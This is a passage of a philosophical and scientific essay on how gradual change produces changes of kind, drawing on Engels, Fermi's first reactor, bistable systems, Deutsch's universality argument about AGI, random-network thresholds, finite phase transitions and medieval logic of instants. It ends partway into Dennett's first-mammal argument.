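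In *Anti-Dühring*, written in the 1870s, Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels described the boiling and freezing points of water as nodes on Hegel's line. In *Dialectics of Nature*, he presented "the transformation of quantity into quality" as a law that holds throughout nature, society and thought. A body's quality changes, he wrote, only when it gains or loses matter or energy, and most physical constants are just names for the points where this happens. Many of his examples came from chemistry. Two oxygen atoms make ordinary oxygen and three make ozone, which smells and reacts differently. Adding one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms at a time to methane produces a series of new substances, from gases to solids.

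These examples don't all follow the same pattern. Water stays liquid through a hundred small steps and then changes, whereas every step in the methane series produces a new substance. If the law covers both, we can't use it to predict whether a change of kind will come only after many steps or at every step.

An essay in Partisan Review (1938) made two objections. It took the first from the philosopher Sidney Hook, who had argued that the moment of transformation depends on the observer. Someone who cannot see the water inside a radiator notices no change when the water boils or freezes. She notices the room turning from warm to chilly, perhaps when she sneezes. The example shows that people care about different changes, but the water boils at the same temperature whether or not anyone is watching.

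The second objection is stronger. Dmitri Mendeleev saw a gap in his table of the chemical elements and described the missing element, which chemists later discovered and named gallium. Engels credited this success to Hegel's law, which he said Mendeleev had applied unconsciously. According to Partisan Review, the table owed nothing to dialectics. Mendeleev made his prediction from the properties of the neighbouring elements, and nobody could have made it from only the idea that quantity becomes quality. Engels foresaw that critics would call the law trivial, and answered that stating it in general form was still an achievement. That may be true, but a general statement of the pattern doesn't explain it.

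*Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development*, a more recent and sympathetic account, gives three examples of the pattern: trees that become a forest, a raindrop that grows until it falls from a leaf, and land-use rules that become so burdensome that a court treats them as different in kind. These examples show that the pattern leaves open what sets the threshold. The point at which trees become a forest may depend only on how we define the word, and judges have to draw the line for the land-use rules. Only the raindrop clearly has a natural threshold. It falls when its weight exceeds what surface tension can support, a limit that a physicist can calculate.

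Mechanisms like this one explain how small steps can produce a change of kind, which Hegel and Engels only described. There are many such mechanisms, including those that cause phase transitions and make random networks suddenly connect, but three are simple enough to work through here.

### Feedback and the first nuclear reactor

The first mechanism is feedback, in which the output of a process becomes its input. In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and some of those split further nuclei. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Although each split releases more than two neutrons on average, k can be below 1, because many neutrons escape or hit atoms that absorb them.

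Suppose that a steady source adds one neutron per generation and k is 0.9. Each new neutron has on average 0.9 successors in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after, and so on. Once the reaction has settled down, the number of neutrons present is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

This comes to 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Raising k by 0.09 adds 90 neutrons, and then raising it by another 0.009 adds 900. When k reaches 1, the sum no longer has a finite value, and above 1 the reaction grows without a source. If we remove the source when there are 1,000 neutrons, about 368 remain after 1,000 generations with k at 0.999, while with k at 1.001 there are about 2,717.

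In a nuclear chain reaction, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Nuclei split in the same way whether k is 0.999 or 1.001, but that small increase is enough for the reaction to produce neutrons faster than it loses them. An epidemic has a similar threshold at one new infection per patient, and some people think AI research could become self-sustaining in the same way.

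Enrico Fermi's group used this arithmetic in 1942 to find the threshold before they crossed it. They worked at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, whose main task was to find a way to produce plutonium. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016), they built their reactor in an abandoned rackets court under the university's Stagg Field. It was a pile of graphite with lumps of uranium metal and uranium oxide spaced evenly through it.

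Fermi (1952) reported in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that earlier experiments had shown k would be 1.067 for an infinitely large arrangement with uranium metal and 1.039 for one with uranium oxide. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, and a small pile loses a larger share because it has more surface for its volume. Each new layer, about four inches thick, therefore reduced the share lost and raised k slightly.

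The group built the pile in October and November. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They didn't need a separate source, because uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself. These are some of their results:

| Layers built | Foil reading, A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
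| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

It is hard to judge by eye where the readings in the second column will become infinite, so the usual method is to plot their reciprocal, 1/A, which falls to zero at the same point. Fermi refined this method. Even if the material had a k of exactly 1 in an infinite pile, the reading at the centre would grow with the square of the pile's radius, so he divided the square of the effective radius, R, by the reading. With a k of 1, the result would have been the same at every layer. Instead it fell steadily, and the curve reached zero at about layer 56.

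The builders could have made a rough version of the forecast several layers earlier. A straight line through the values for layers 45 and 51 reaches zero soon after layer 54, and a line through those for layers 51 and 54 reaches it just before layer 56. The first line is a little off because the true curve bends, but it would still have shown them that the threshold was close.

As a precaution, they inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before layer 56, and took them out once a day to check how close the pile was to the threshold. They stopped building at layer 57, about one layer past the threshold and before finishing the planned sphere. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. They ran the pile for the first time on 2 December.

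Even with the cadmium fully out, the intensity took about a minute to double. The pile responded more slowly closer to the threshold. When one control strip was a centimetre from the critical position, the pile took about four hours to adjust. Fermi explained that the pile was easy to control by hand because a small share of the neutrons appear after a delay. So a system can change slowly even as it crosses an exact threshold.

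The group could also reverse the transition. When the safety rods slid in at the end of the first run, the intensity dropped at once. A small reduction in k was enough, so the pile had no hysteresis of the kind Raffman predicted for colour words.

### Two stable states

Some systems do have hysteresis. If someone presses a light switch slowly, it moves a little, then flips, and it doesn't flip back when she lets go. She has to push it the other way, past another point. A switch like this has two stable positions, and the simplest equation for such a system is

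dx/dt = r + x − x³.

Here x is the state of the system, and r is the control variable, which somebody changes gradually. The left side, dx/dt, is the rate at which x changes. If it is positive, x rises; if negative, x falls; and if zero, x stays where it is.

When r is 0, x can stay at −1, 0 or 1. But if something nudges x from 0 to 0.1, dx/dt is 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, so x keeps moving away from 0. If something nudges it from 1 to 1.1, dx/dt is 1.1 − 1.331 = −0.231, so x falls back to 1. By the same reasoning, x returns to −1 after a small push. The states −1 and 1 are therefore stable, and 0 is not. In this respect x is like a ball in a landscape with valleys at −1 and 1 and a hill between them at 0.

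Raising r tilts the landscape towards the right-hand valley. The left-hand valley gets shallower, its lowest point and the top of the hill move closer together, and eventually they meet and the valley disappears. Mathematicians call the point where this happens a *fold*. At a fold, r + x − x³ is zero, and so is its slope, 1 − 3x². For the left-hand valley, the second condition gives x = −1/√3, or about −0.577. Putting this into the first gives

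r = x³ − x = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385.

By symmetry, the right-hand valley disappears when r falls to about −0.385. Between these two values, both valleys exist, and the ball's position depends on where it came from. The table shows where x settles as r rises slowly from a low value and then falls slowly from a high one.

| r | x while r is rising | x while r is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
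| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Suppose r rises in steps of 0.01 and x has time to settle after each step. The step from 0.37 to 0.38 moves x by about 0.04, from −0.67 to −0.63. The next step, to 0.39, is the same size but moves x by about 1.79, to 1.16, which is more than forty times as far. Lowering r back to 0.38 only moves x to 1.15, and x won't return to the left-hand valley until r falls below −0.385.

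The step from r = 0.38 to 0.39 triggered the jump, but only because the earlier steps had brought the system to the edge of a fold. A step of the same size at r = 0 would have moved x by about 0.005. The last step explains why x jumped when it did, but to explain why x could jump at all, we also need the two valleys and the earlier steps that made one of them so shallow.

In this system, the same small step matters a great deal at one point and hardly at all elsewhere. A step too small to matter at the start can matter later, contrary to a common reading of the argument of the heap. So we can't show that a series of changes is harmless by testing a few of the early ones.

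Real systems also suffer random disturbances, which can make the jump happen earlier. When r is 0, a disturbance must push x a full unit, from −1 to the hilltop at 0, before x will cross to the other valley. By the time r is 0.38, the hilltop is at about −0.52, so a push of 0.11 is enough. Two identical systems may therefore jump at slightly different values of r if a disturbance hits only one of them. The fold is the latest point at which the jump can happen while r is rising.

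### Universality

A small addition can also make a limited system able to do everything in a certain class. Digital circuits, whose signals are either 0 or 1, provide a simple example. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. Many useful circuits can be built from these gates alone, but none can turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Changing an input of either gate from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0, so the same is true of any combination of them, however large.

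If she also gets NOT gates, which reverse a signal, the limit disappears, and she can build a circuit for any table of inputs and outputs. No number of extra AND gates would have made this possible. For each row that should give 1, she builds a small circuit that gives 1 for that row and no other, and then she connects these circuits with OR gates.

Computers have a similar threshold. If a machine can only work through a list of instructions once, from top to bottom, it always stops after a limited number of steps, and there are many programs it can't run. Suppose it can also jump back to an earlier instruction, depending on what is in its memory. With a few suitable basic operations and as much memory as it needs, the machine is then *universal*, which means it can run any program that any other computer can run.

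David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, calls this kind of change a "jump to universality" and thinks that minds went through one. He starts from the claim that all thinking is computation. Since one universal computer can imitate any other, Deutsch (2019) concludes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that human brains can think anything that an AGI can. They would differ only in speed and memory, which technology could make equal. On this view, no machine could ever surpass us in the way we surpass insects.

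He also thinks that people are universal in another sense, as explainers. In passages from *The Beginning of Infinity* reproduced in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he argues that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. Claiming that only a superior mind could grasp something, he says, amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. He guesses that every true AI would also be a general-purpose explainer, and therefore a person. Because abilities such as explanation and consciousness seem to have arrived together in humans, he tentatively assumes that they can't arrive separately, and expects AI to come in one jump "starting from something much less powerful".

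If Deutsch is right, steady progress on particular tasks is weak evidence of how close a system is to general intelligence. On his view, making a chatbot better at imitating a person does not lead to thinking, just as adding more AND gates does not produce a NOT gate. In the 2019 essay he also denies that adding one fixed function after another will eventually produce generality.

The weakest part of the argument is the move from computing to understanding. One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably work out an enormous number by following rules and still not understand the result. Another points out that he could have learned the rules of Boolean logic in kindergarten, and so could have carried out any computation one step at a time, but nobody could have taught him then what group theory implies for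 semiconductors. Deutsch's defenders reply that he never equated the two kinds of universality. They are right, since he treats being an explainer as a further ability, but then the mathematics of universal computers doesn't prove that people have this ability, and he needs a separate argument.

Even if people do have universality, it doesn't guarantee competence in practice. A supercomputer that carries out 10¹⁸ operations a second can finish a program of that length in one second. A person could work through the same program with pencil and paper, but at one operation a second she would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

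The same difficulty arises for explanation. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer told Deutsch that, according to a national literacy survey, between 21% and 24% of American adults couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether those people could explain quantum computing, and whether the theory fails if they can't. One possible defence is that they lack training or interest, not the capacity. But the same defence is available for any failure, so failures can hardly count against the theory.

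In Deutsch's account of prehistory, creative capacity came long before creative performance. He believes our ancestors could already think creatively hundreds of thousands of years ago but invented almost nothing in all that time, because their cultures punished anyone who tried something new. If he is right, the most important threshold in the history of intelligence produced almost no visible change for thousands of generations. Under a performance-based definition of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, that jump would not have counted until long after it happened.

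### Saying where the threshold is

People who understand the mechanism behind a threshold can say where it lies before the system crosses it. Fermi's group could tell from the first 54 layers that the pile would become critical at about layer 56. Anyone who knows the equation for the two valleys can work out, without changing r, that the jump comes by the time r reaches 0.385. We can also know that a box of AND and OR gates lacks exactly one kind of part without building any circuits.

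Hegel's nodal line does not pass this test. It gives us a reason to look for a boiling point but no way to work out what it is, and Engels wrote that the point is fixed separately "for each individual case". Deutsch's claim about minds does not pass yet either. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that AGI must be possible because computers can in principle imitate any physical object, but he says that nobody is close to knowing how brains do what they do. He doesn't identify the missing part, and he expects that we will know an AGI when we see one.

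He could still be right that there is a jump. Water boiled at a definite temperature long before anyone could explain why. But until somebody identifies the missing part, we can't use his theory to tell whether a machine without general intelligence needs one small addition to get it or a thousand.

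## How sharp is a real transition?

Fermi could predict the layer at which his pile would become critical. Many other transitions happen over a range, and mathematicians can sometimes work out exactly how wide it is. The standard example is a random network that gains one link at a time.

### The giant component

A random network can be built by starting with a large number of nodes and adding links between random pairs. A *component*, or cluster, is a set of nodes that can all be reached from one another by following links. At first every cluster is small. Around 1960 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi found that the network changes in kind when it has about half as many links as nodes. Small clusters then begin to merge into one that contains a sizeable share of the whole network, called the *giant component*.

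Let c be the mean degree, the average number of links per node. Each link has two ends, so a network of 1,000,000 nodes reaches c = 1 with its 500,000th link. A search that follows links outward from one node finds about c new nodes from each node it reaches, so c works like the multiplication factor in a chain reaction. The search soon dies out if c is below 1, but may keep growing if c is above 1. *A survey of statistical network models* (2009) explains that one giant cluster forms, rather than several, because searches that keep growing from different starting points will almost certainly run into each other.

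The share S of nodes in the giant cluster follows from a short argument. A node is outside the cluster if none of its neighbours is in it. It has c neighbours on average, of which cS are in the cluster, and in a large random network the chance of having none there is exp(−cS). This chance must equal 1 − S, so

S = 1 − exp(−cS).

Up to c = 1, the only solution is S = 0. Above 1 there is a second solution, which gives the size of the giant cluster. It is about 0.18 at c = 1.1, 0.58 at 1.5 and 0.80 at 2. The share doesn't jump at c = 1. Just above that point it is roughly 2(c − 1), so at c = 1.001 the cluster holds only about 0.2% of the nodes. The graph of S against c has a kink at 1 but no gap. (A different rule for adding links, known as explosive percolation, once seemed to produce a gap, but that claim was mistaken.)

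The best evidence that this is a change of kind, and not just the start of a slope, comes from comparing networks of different sizes. According to *A simple branching process approach to the phase transition in G(n,p)* (Bollobás and Riordan, 2012), the largest cluster in a network of n nodes grows like the logarithm of n when c is below 1, like n^(2/3) when c is exactly 1, and in proportion to n when c is above 1. Going from a thousand nodes to a million makes the largest cluster roughly twice as big below the threshold, 100 times as big at it, and 1,000 times as big above it. The largest cluster therefore follows a different growth pattern in each case, even though S changes continuously.

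In a finite network the border between these patterns is blurred. *θ(p_c, ℤ^d) = 0?* (2026) gives an example with 500 nodes and a mean degree of almost exactly 1. The largest cluster has 67 nodes and the second largest has 45, so there is no clear giant, but the network no longer consists only of tiny clusters. *Multiscale genesis of a tiny giant for percolation on scale-free random graphs* (2021) notes that large finite networks typically have a *critical window* rather than a unique transition value. Inside this window, the sizes of the largest clusters vary a lot from one random network to the next.

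*On the Critical Window for Adaptable 2-Colorability* (2026) recounts that the width of this window, as a fraction of the threshold, is on the order of n^(−1/3), or about 10% for a thousand nodes and 1% for a million. No single link creates the giant cluster. In a network of a million nodes at c = 1, the largest clusters have on the order of 10,000 nodes each, so even a link that joins two of them adds only about 1% of the network to the largest cluster.

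### Sharp and coarse thresholds

"Giant" is somewhat vague, but "connected" has an exact meaning. A network is connected if there is a path between every pair of nodes. If links are added one at a time, exactly one of them makes the network connected. That link's position in the sequence varies each time the process is repeated, and the useful question is how widely.

Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, gives the standard way to answer this. Suppose each possible link in a network is present with probability p, and consider a *monotone* property, one that adding links can never destroy. As p rises from 0 to 1, so does the chance that the network has the property. The threshold's location is roughly the value of p at which this chance is 50%, and its width is the range of p over which the chance climbs from, say, 5% to 95%. A threshold is *sharp* if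 the width divided by the location tends to zero as the system grows, and *coarse* if it doesn't.

Coin flips are the simplest case of a sharp threshold. Suppose someone flips 100 biased coins and wants at least a third of them to land heads. Her chance of success rises from 5% to 95% as each coin's chance of heads goes from about 26% to 41%. With 10,000 coins, the same rise happens between about 32.6% and 34.1%. The threshold is still at one third, but the range is a tenth as wide, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of coins.

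For connectivity, the obstacle is isolated nodes, which have no links at all. If the link probability is

p = (ln n + a)/n,

the average number of isolated nodes is close to exp(−a). In a large network this number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare events, so the chance that there are none is exp(−exp(−a)). Erdős and Rényi proved that this is also the limiting chance that the network is connected. In a large network, the link that reaches the last isolated node almost always connects everything else too.

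The chance is 5% when a is about −1.10 and 95% when a is about 2.97, so the width is about 4.07/n. Taking (ln n)/n as the location, the relative width is 4.07/ln n, which is about 59% for a thousand nodes and 29% for a million. With a thousand nodes, the decisive link could easily be the 3,000th or the 4,500th. The threshold is sharp by the definition, but the relative width shrinks so slowly that it reaches 10% only when the network has more than 10¹⁷ nodes.

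Containing a triangle, three nodes that all link to one another, is a property with a coarse threshold. When p = c/n, the chance of at least one triangle tends to 1 − exp(−c³/6), which is 5% at c = 0.68 and 95% at c = 2.62. This limit does not depend on n, so going from 5% to 95% takes nearly a fourfold increase in links whether the network has a thousand nodes or a billion.

| Property | Relative width, 1,000 nodes or coins | Relative width, 1,000,000 |
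|---|---|---|
| At least a third of the coins land heads | 15% | 0.5% |
| The network is connected | 59% | 29% |
| The network contains a triangle | 121% | 121% |

Even a coarse threshold has a limited width. If a random network has a 5% chance of having a monotone property, the chance that none of sixty independent copies has it is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. Laying the copies on top of one another therefore produces a network with over a 95% chance of having the property. This means that multiplying the link probability by sixty is always enough to raise the chance from 5% to over 95%. Béla Bollobás and Andrew Thomason proved that every monotone property has a threshold in this loose sense.

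Friedgut and Kalai (1996), in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, proved a stronger result for networks. For any monotone property that doesn't depend on how the nodes are labelled, a small increase in p takes a large network from almost certainly lacking the property to almost certainly having it. The increase needed is at most a constant divided by log n. The proof relies on symmetry, meaning that no link is more important than any other. Without symmetry, the transition can be gradual. For example, the chance that the first coin lands heads rises from 5% to 95% only as p does the same, however many other coins there are.

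In the title of their paper, "sharp" means only that the width shrinks to zero. Perkins uses the word in a stricter sense, that the width shrinks relative to the location. Triangles meet the weaker standard, because the range from 0.68/n to 2.62/n narrows as n grows, but they fail the stricter one. Friedgut later found a criterion for the stricter sense, which *Combinatorial theorems relative to a random set* (2014) summarises roughly as follows: thresholds are sharp for properties that depend on the whole network and coarse for those that depend on a small part of it. A triangle needs only three links in one place, whereas connectivity depends on every node.

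Mathematicians can sometimes show that a threshold is sharp before they know where it is. Perkins gives the example of Latin squares, grids in which no number appears twice in any row or column. Suppose each cell may contain only numbers from its own random list. Ashwin Sah, Mehtaab Sawhney and Michael Simkin proved a rough upper bound on how long the lists must be for a complete square to exist. The bound did not locate the threshold, but it showed that the threshold was sharp. So being unable to locate a threshold doesn't prove that the change is gradual.

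### Why a finite system has no exact singularity

Physicists have to deal with the same problem in boiling water and magnets. Thermodynamics, which describes heat and matter without reference to atoms, represents a phase transition as a *singularity*, a point where some quantity jumps or its graph has a kink. Statistical mechanics tries to derive the same behaviour from the atoms. It starts from the *partition function*,

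Z = Σ exp(−E/kT),

which adds one term for each possible arrangement of the atoms. E is the energy of the arrangement, T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. The free energy is −kT ln Z, and physicists obtain quantities such as magnetisation and density from how it changes.

Each term in the sum is positive and varies smoothly with temperature, so the sum of finitely many terms is also smooth, and so is its logarithm. A system with finitely many possible arrangements therefore has no jumps or kinks, however many atoms it contains. Leo Kadanoff, a physicist who helped develop the modern theory of phase transitions, concluded that they require an infinite system. The question was already controversial in 1937, when Hendrik Kramers put it to a vote at a conference.

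A magnet shows how the infinite system relates to real ones. *Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) begins with a single atomic magnet that can point up (+1) or down (−1). In an outside field of strength h, in suitable units, its average direction is tanh h, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as h increases. As an extreme case, suppose that N such magnets always flip together. Their average direction is then tanh(Nh), which rises from −0.9 to 0.9 as h increases by about 2.94/N. That is 0.029 for a hundred magnets and about 3 × 10⁻²³ for 10²³. The curve is smooth for every finite N, but it approaches a jump at h = 0 as N goes to infinity.

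In a real magnet, neighbouring atoms only tend to line up, which makes the calculation much harder, but Butterfield describes the same steepening. Physicists usually take the limit by letting the number of particles and the volume go to infinity together at constant density. This removes edge effects and makes the very steep slope vertical. Kadanoff remarked that a casual observer of a large system would think the change was sudden, while an astute one would look more closely and see a very steep rise.

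### Artefact or real event?

If only infinite systems have phase transitions, and a kettle of water is finite, can a kettle boil? The philosopher Craig Callender set out the problem as four claims that can't all be true:

1. Real systems have finitely many particles.
2. Real systems undergo phase transitions.
3. Phase transitions occur only where the partition function has a singularity.
4. Statistical mechanics describes phase transitions.

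Callender rejects the third because he thinks it takes a definition from thermodynamics too literally. Physicists have good reasons to represent boiling as a singularity in thermodynamics, but it doesn't follow that atoms must produce one. The functions for a real kettle are smooth and only approximate a singularity, so on this view boiling is real and the exact singularity is an artefact of the mathematics.

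Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, objects that this leaves out a real feature of the world. Liquid and vapour differ in kind, and he thinks a faithful description of a real discontinuity needs a curve with a kink, because "smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear." His best example is a dripping tap, where one body of water becomes two. The equations for the drip treat water as a continuous fluid whose neck shrinks to nothing. They correctly describe the shape of the neck just before it breaks, which is the same however the drop formed. Tracking every molecule would add detail that makes almost no difference to that shape.

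Batterman's argument is strongest at *critical points*, such as the temperature at which a heated magnet loses its magnetisation. Just below that temperature, the magnetisation is proportional to a power of the distance to it. The measured power is about 0.325, but a simple theory that replaces each atom's neighbours with their average effect predicts 0.5. The theory fails because fluctuations become correlated over increasingly long distances near the critical temperature. Batterman concludes that at such a point a finite system isn't even approximately like the infinite one in the way that matters.

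Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, replies by distinguishing the limit of a system's properties from the properties of an infinite system. Every sphere has a centre, however large it is. But as its radius grows without limit, its surface approaches a flat plane, which has no centre. Norton also shows that an infinite row of masses connected by springs can start moving with no cause, violating the conservation of energy, though no finite row can. When an infinite system conflicts with the finite ones, physicists adjust the infinite system to match, which would make little sense if it were the more faithful description.

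According to Norton, the methods that give the right power at critical points don't need an infinite system either. They repeatedly replace groups of neighbouring atoms with single units and track how the description changes. This works only for finite systems, because the partition function of an infinite one is zero or infinity. The results come from taking limits of the properties of finite systems. According to a Rotman Institute of Philosophy report on one of his talks, he also argued that if phase transitions required infinite systems, they would refute the atomic theory of matter.

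Butterfield tries to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two meanings of "phase transition". An exact singularity exists only in the infinite limit, but the steep change that people observe occurs in ordinary finite systems. He endorses a proposal from Paul Mainwood, whose *Phase Transitions in Finite Systems* (2005) addresses the same paradox. Under this proposal, a finite system has a phase transition if its free energy would develop a singularity in the infinite limit. To exclude trivial cases, such as four atomic magnets in a square, we can add that the system must be large enough or its curve steep enough. "Enough" is vague, but Mainwood and Butterfield accept that, since "boil" is vague as well.

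Callender, Norton and Butterfield seem to have the stronger case. Batterman's drop shows that a change of kind is real, but not that it is perfectly abrupt. He accepts that his equations fail once the neck is only a few molecules wide. At that scale it may be unclear exactly when the drop splits, even though there are two drops afterwards. He is right that the infinite theory explains why very different systems behave alike near a transition, but it can do this without being literally true of any of them.

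The smoothness of a finite system can also have observable effects. Near a critical point, the distance over which fluctuations are correlated grows until it is comparable with the size of the system. Butterfield explains that a peak that looked infinite then turns out to be tall and narrow but finite. In a large sample, this happens so close to the critical point that ordinary experimental error hides it. The peak is more rounded in smaller systems, and physicists can study how the rounding changes with size, a method called finite-size scaling. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg use this method in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) to argue that large finite systems have "incipient singularities".

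People can therefore measure sharpness, but they have to stipulate where the transition starts and ends. For connectivity, measuring from 1% to 99% instead of from 5% to 95% raises the relative width from 59% to 89% for a thousand nodes, and from 29% to 44% for a million. But wherever people set the start and end, the relative width for connectivity halves between a thousand nodes and a million, and the triangle's width doesn't shrink.

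A transition can also be real without having an exact location. In a random network of a million nodes, nobody can pick out the link that created the giant cluster, and the best estimate is a window of several thousand links around the 500,000th. But the network has no giant cluster at 450,000 links, and at 550,000 it almost certainly has one of about 176,000 nodes.

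## At what moment does a gradual change happen?

When links join a random network one at a time, exactly one of them makes the network connected. Even a change that can be located this exactly raises an old puzzle about when it happens. Suppose a parked car starts moving at exactly noon. If it is already moving at noon, it seems to have started earlier, but if it is still at rest at noon, it is hard to see when it starts. According to Zucchi (2017), the first known version of this puzzle is in Plato's *Parmenides*.

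### Leaving and arriving

If time is continuous, the car can't have both a last instant of rest and a first instant of motion, as Robert Nozick observed in a passage that Maitzen (2017) quotes in *Substantial Change*. If these were the same instant, the car would be at rest and moving at once. If they were different, there would be a stretch of time between them when it was doing neither, because continuous time has more instants between any two.

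Aristotle argued in *Physics* that the end of a change has a first moment but the beginning doesn't. Suppose a man walks to Thebes and arrives at noon. Noon is the first moment at which he has arrived, and it has no duration. If the first time at which he had arrived lasted a minute, we could divide that minute in half. If he had already arrived in the first half, then the first time was that half and not the whole minute. If he was still walking in the first half, then he had not arrived for the whole minute. The same argument rules out any shorter period.

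When a man who was standing still starts to walk, there is no first moment at which he is walking. It can't be the last moment at which he stood still, and it can't come immediately after that moment, because there is always another moment between any two. It can't be a short stretch of time, such as a second, either, because he was also walking in the first half of that second, and in the first half of that half, and so on without end. Aristotle concluded that whatever is changing has already changed. For example, by the time the man has gone a metre, he has already gone half a metre.

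In modern terms, this follows because the man's position changes continuously. If he were still short of Thebes at noon, he would also be short of it for some time afterwards, so the period he spends in Thebes has a first instant. The period he spends away from home has no first instant, because he is still at home at the instant he sets off. The same is true of anything that grows continuously. When a girl grows past 150 cm, there is a first moment when she is at least 150 cm tall, but no first moment when she is more than 150 cm tall.

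### Rules for "begins" and "ceases"

Medieval logicians turned these ideas into rules for the words "begins" and "ceases". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Heytesbury* (2018), on a fourteenth-century Oxford logician, gives two ways to explain each. A thing begins at an instant if it exists then but did not immediately before, or if it does not exist then but will immediately after. A thing ceases at an instant if it exists then but will not immediately after, or if it does not exist then but did immediately before. Because no instant comes directly before another, "immediately before" has to mean throughout some stretch of time, however short, leading up to the instant.

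Many logicians chose between these explanations by asking what sort of thing was changing. A permanent thing, such as a statue, exists all at once, while a successive thing, such as a race, happens one part after another. The usual rule was that a race has neither a first nor a last instant, and that a statue has a first instant but no last one. When somebody smashes the statue, there is a first instant at which it no longer exists. Jansen (2001), reviewing Niko Strobach's *The Moment of Change*, calls this treatment of objects the typical view of the Middle Ages and traces it to Aristotle. Walter Burley's *De primo et ultimo instanti* was the most popular medieval work on the subject, according to *Walter Burley on the Incipit and Desinit of an Instant of Time* (2017).

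William of Ockham, in *Summa Logicae*, thought it unreasonable to have different rules for permanent and successive things. On his account, "Socrates begins to be white" always means that Socrates is white now and was not white immediately before, and "Socrates ceases to be white" means that he is white now and will not be white immediately after. This has an odd result in continuous time. If Socrates has a last instant of being white, he has no first instant of not being white, so he ceases to be white without beginning to be non-white. *William of Ockham on the Instant of Change* argues that when Ockham had to deal with continuous changes in qualities, in his later questions on Aristotle's *Physics*, he was forced to give up the claim that the distinction between permanent and successive things is irrelevant.

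Ockham also noticed that people use "begins" loosely. They say a tree is beginning to bloom when it already bloomed yesterday, or a priest is beginning Mass when he has already said the opening prayer. In this sense "now" covers a short period around the present, and it doesn't matter which side of the boundary a single instant falls on.

Heytesbury showed that two motions can begin differently even when neither has a first instant. Suppose Plato and Socrates start to move at the same time. Plato's acceleration is constant, while Socrates's starts at zero and grows steadily. In suitable units, Plato's speed after t seconds is t and Socrates's is t²/2. Plato is then 20 times as fast after a tenth of a second and 2,000 times as fast after a thousandth, and the ratio grows without limit as t shrinks to zero. Heytesbury concluded that both begin to move infinitely slowly, but Socrates infinitely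 more slowly than Plato.

### The car at noon

At noon the car could be at rest, moving, both or neither. Aristotle chose "neither", because he thought motion and rest both take time. If a fast runner could cover a metre in an instant, a runner half as fast would cover half a metre in the same instant. The fast runner would then have covered that half-metre in less than an instant, which is impossible. Nothing can be at rest in an instant either, because resting means being in the same condition as before, and an instant has no earlier part.

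Calculus gives speed at an instant a meaning that Aristotle didn't have, as the value that the average speed approaches over shorter and shorter periods around that instant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Change and Inconsistency* uses this definition to settle some cases. If the car has gone t² metres t seconds after noon, its speed is 2t metres per second, which is zero at noon. So the car is at rest at noon and its motion has no first instant, but noon is still the answer to "when did it start?"

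Now suppose the car could go from 0 to 1 metre per second at noon without passing through the speeds in between. Its average speed is 0 over any period that ends at noon and 1 over any period that starts then, so calculus gives it no speed at noon. Richard Sorabji and several others hold that a changing thing is always in exactly one of the two states at the boundary, but it is hard to find a reason to prefer either speed here. Charles Hamblin answered "neither" and gave up the *law of excluded middle*, the principle that every statement or its negation is true. Graham Priest, following Hegel, answered "both" and accepted that some contradictions are true.

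One argument for Priest's view compares a ball at the top of its flight with a ball lying on a shelf. Both have a speed of zero, but only the first is in the middle of a change, so it seems that something about it at that instant must make the difference. Perhaps it is both in its present state and already leaving it. But this argument assumes that whether something is changing at an instant depends only on that instant. If it depends on where the ball is just before and just after, we can explain the difference without a contradiction.

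Jansen describes a compromise that Bertrand Russell, David Bostock and Norman Kretzmann favoured. Exactly one of "moving" and "not moving" has to be true of the car at noon, because the two are contradictory. But "moving" and "at rest" are both positive descriptions, so neither has to be true. The car that skips from 0 to 1 is therefore not moving at noon, but it isn't at rest either. This looks like the best answer, because it requires no change to logic and no arbitrary choice of speed. We can't picture a car that is neither moving nor at rest, but perhaps we shouldn't expect to picture something that lasts no time.

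Perhaps no real car moves like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the world might contain only smooth changes, in which case the problem is hypothetical. Those changes would have to be very smooth, though. The first car's speed doesn't jump, but its acceleration jumps from 0 to 2 metres per second squared at noon, so we could ask the same question about whether it is accelerating.

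This problem is separate from vagueness. "Has a speed of zero" is exact, and we know the boundary is at noon. The only question is which state that instant belongs to, and people can often settle it by choosing between "at least" and "more than". With the row of 1,001 men, nobody can say where the boundary is to within several centimetres. But if "tall" does have a sharp boundary, the row has both a last tall man and a first man who isn't tall, because neighbours have nobody between them. Continuous time can't have both a last instant of one state and a first instant of the next, because there are always more instants between any two.

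### The first mammal

Generations have neighbours too, and Daniel Dennett used them in an argument that he adapted from the philosopher David Sanford. It is supposed to prove that there have never been any mammals:

1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
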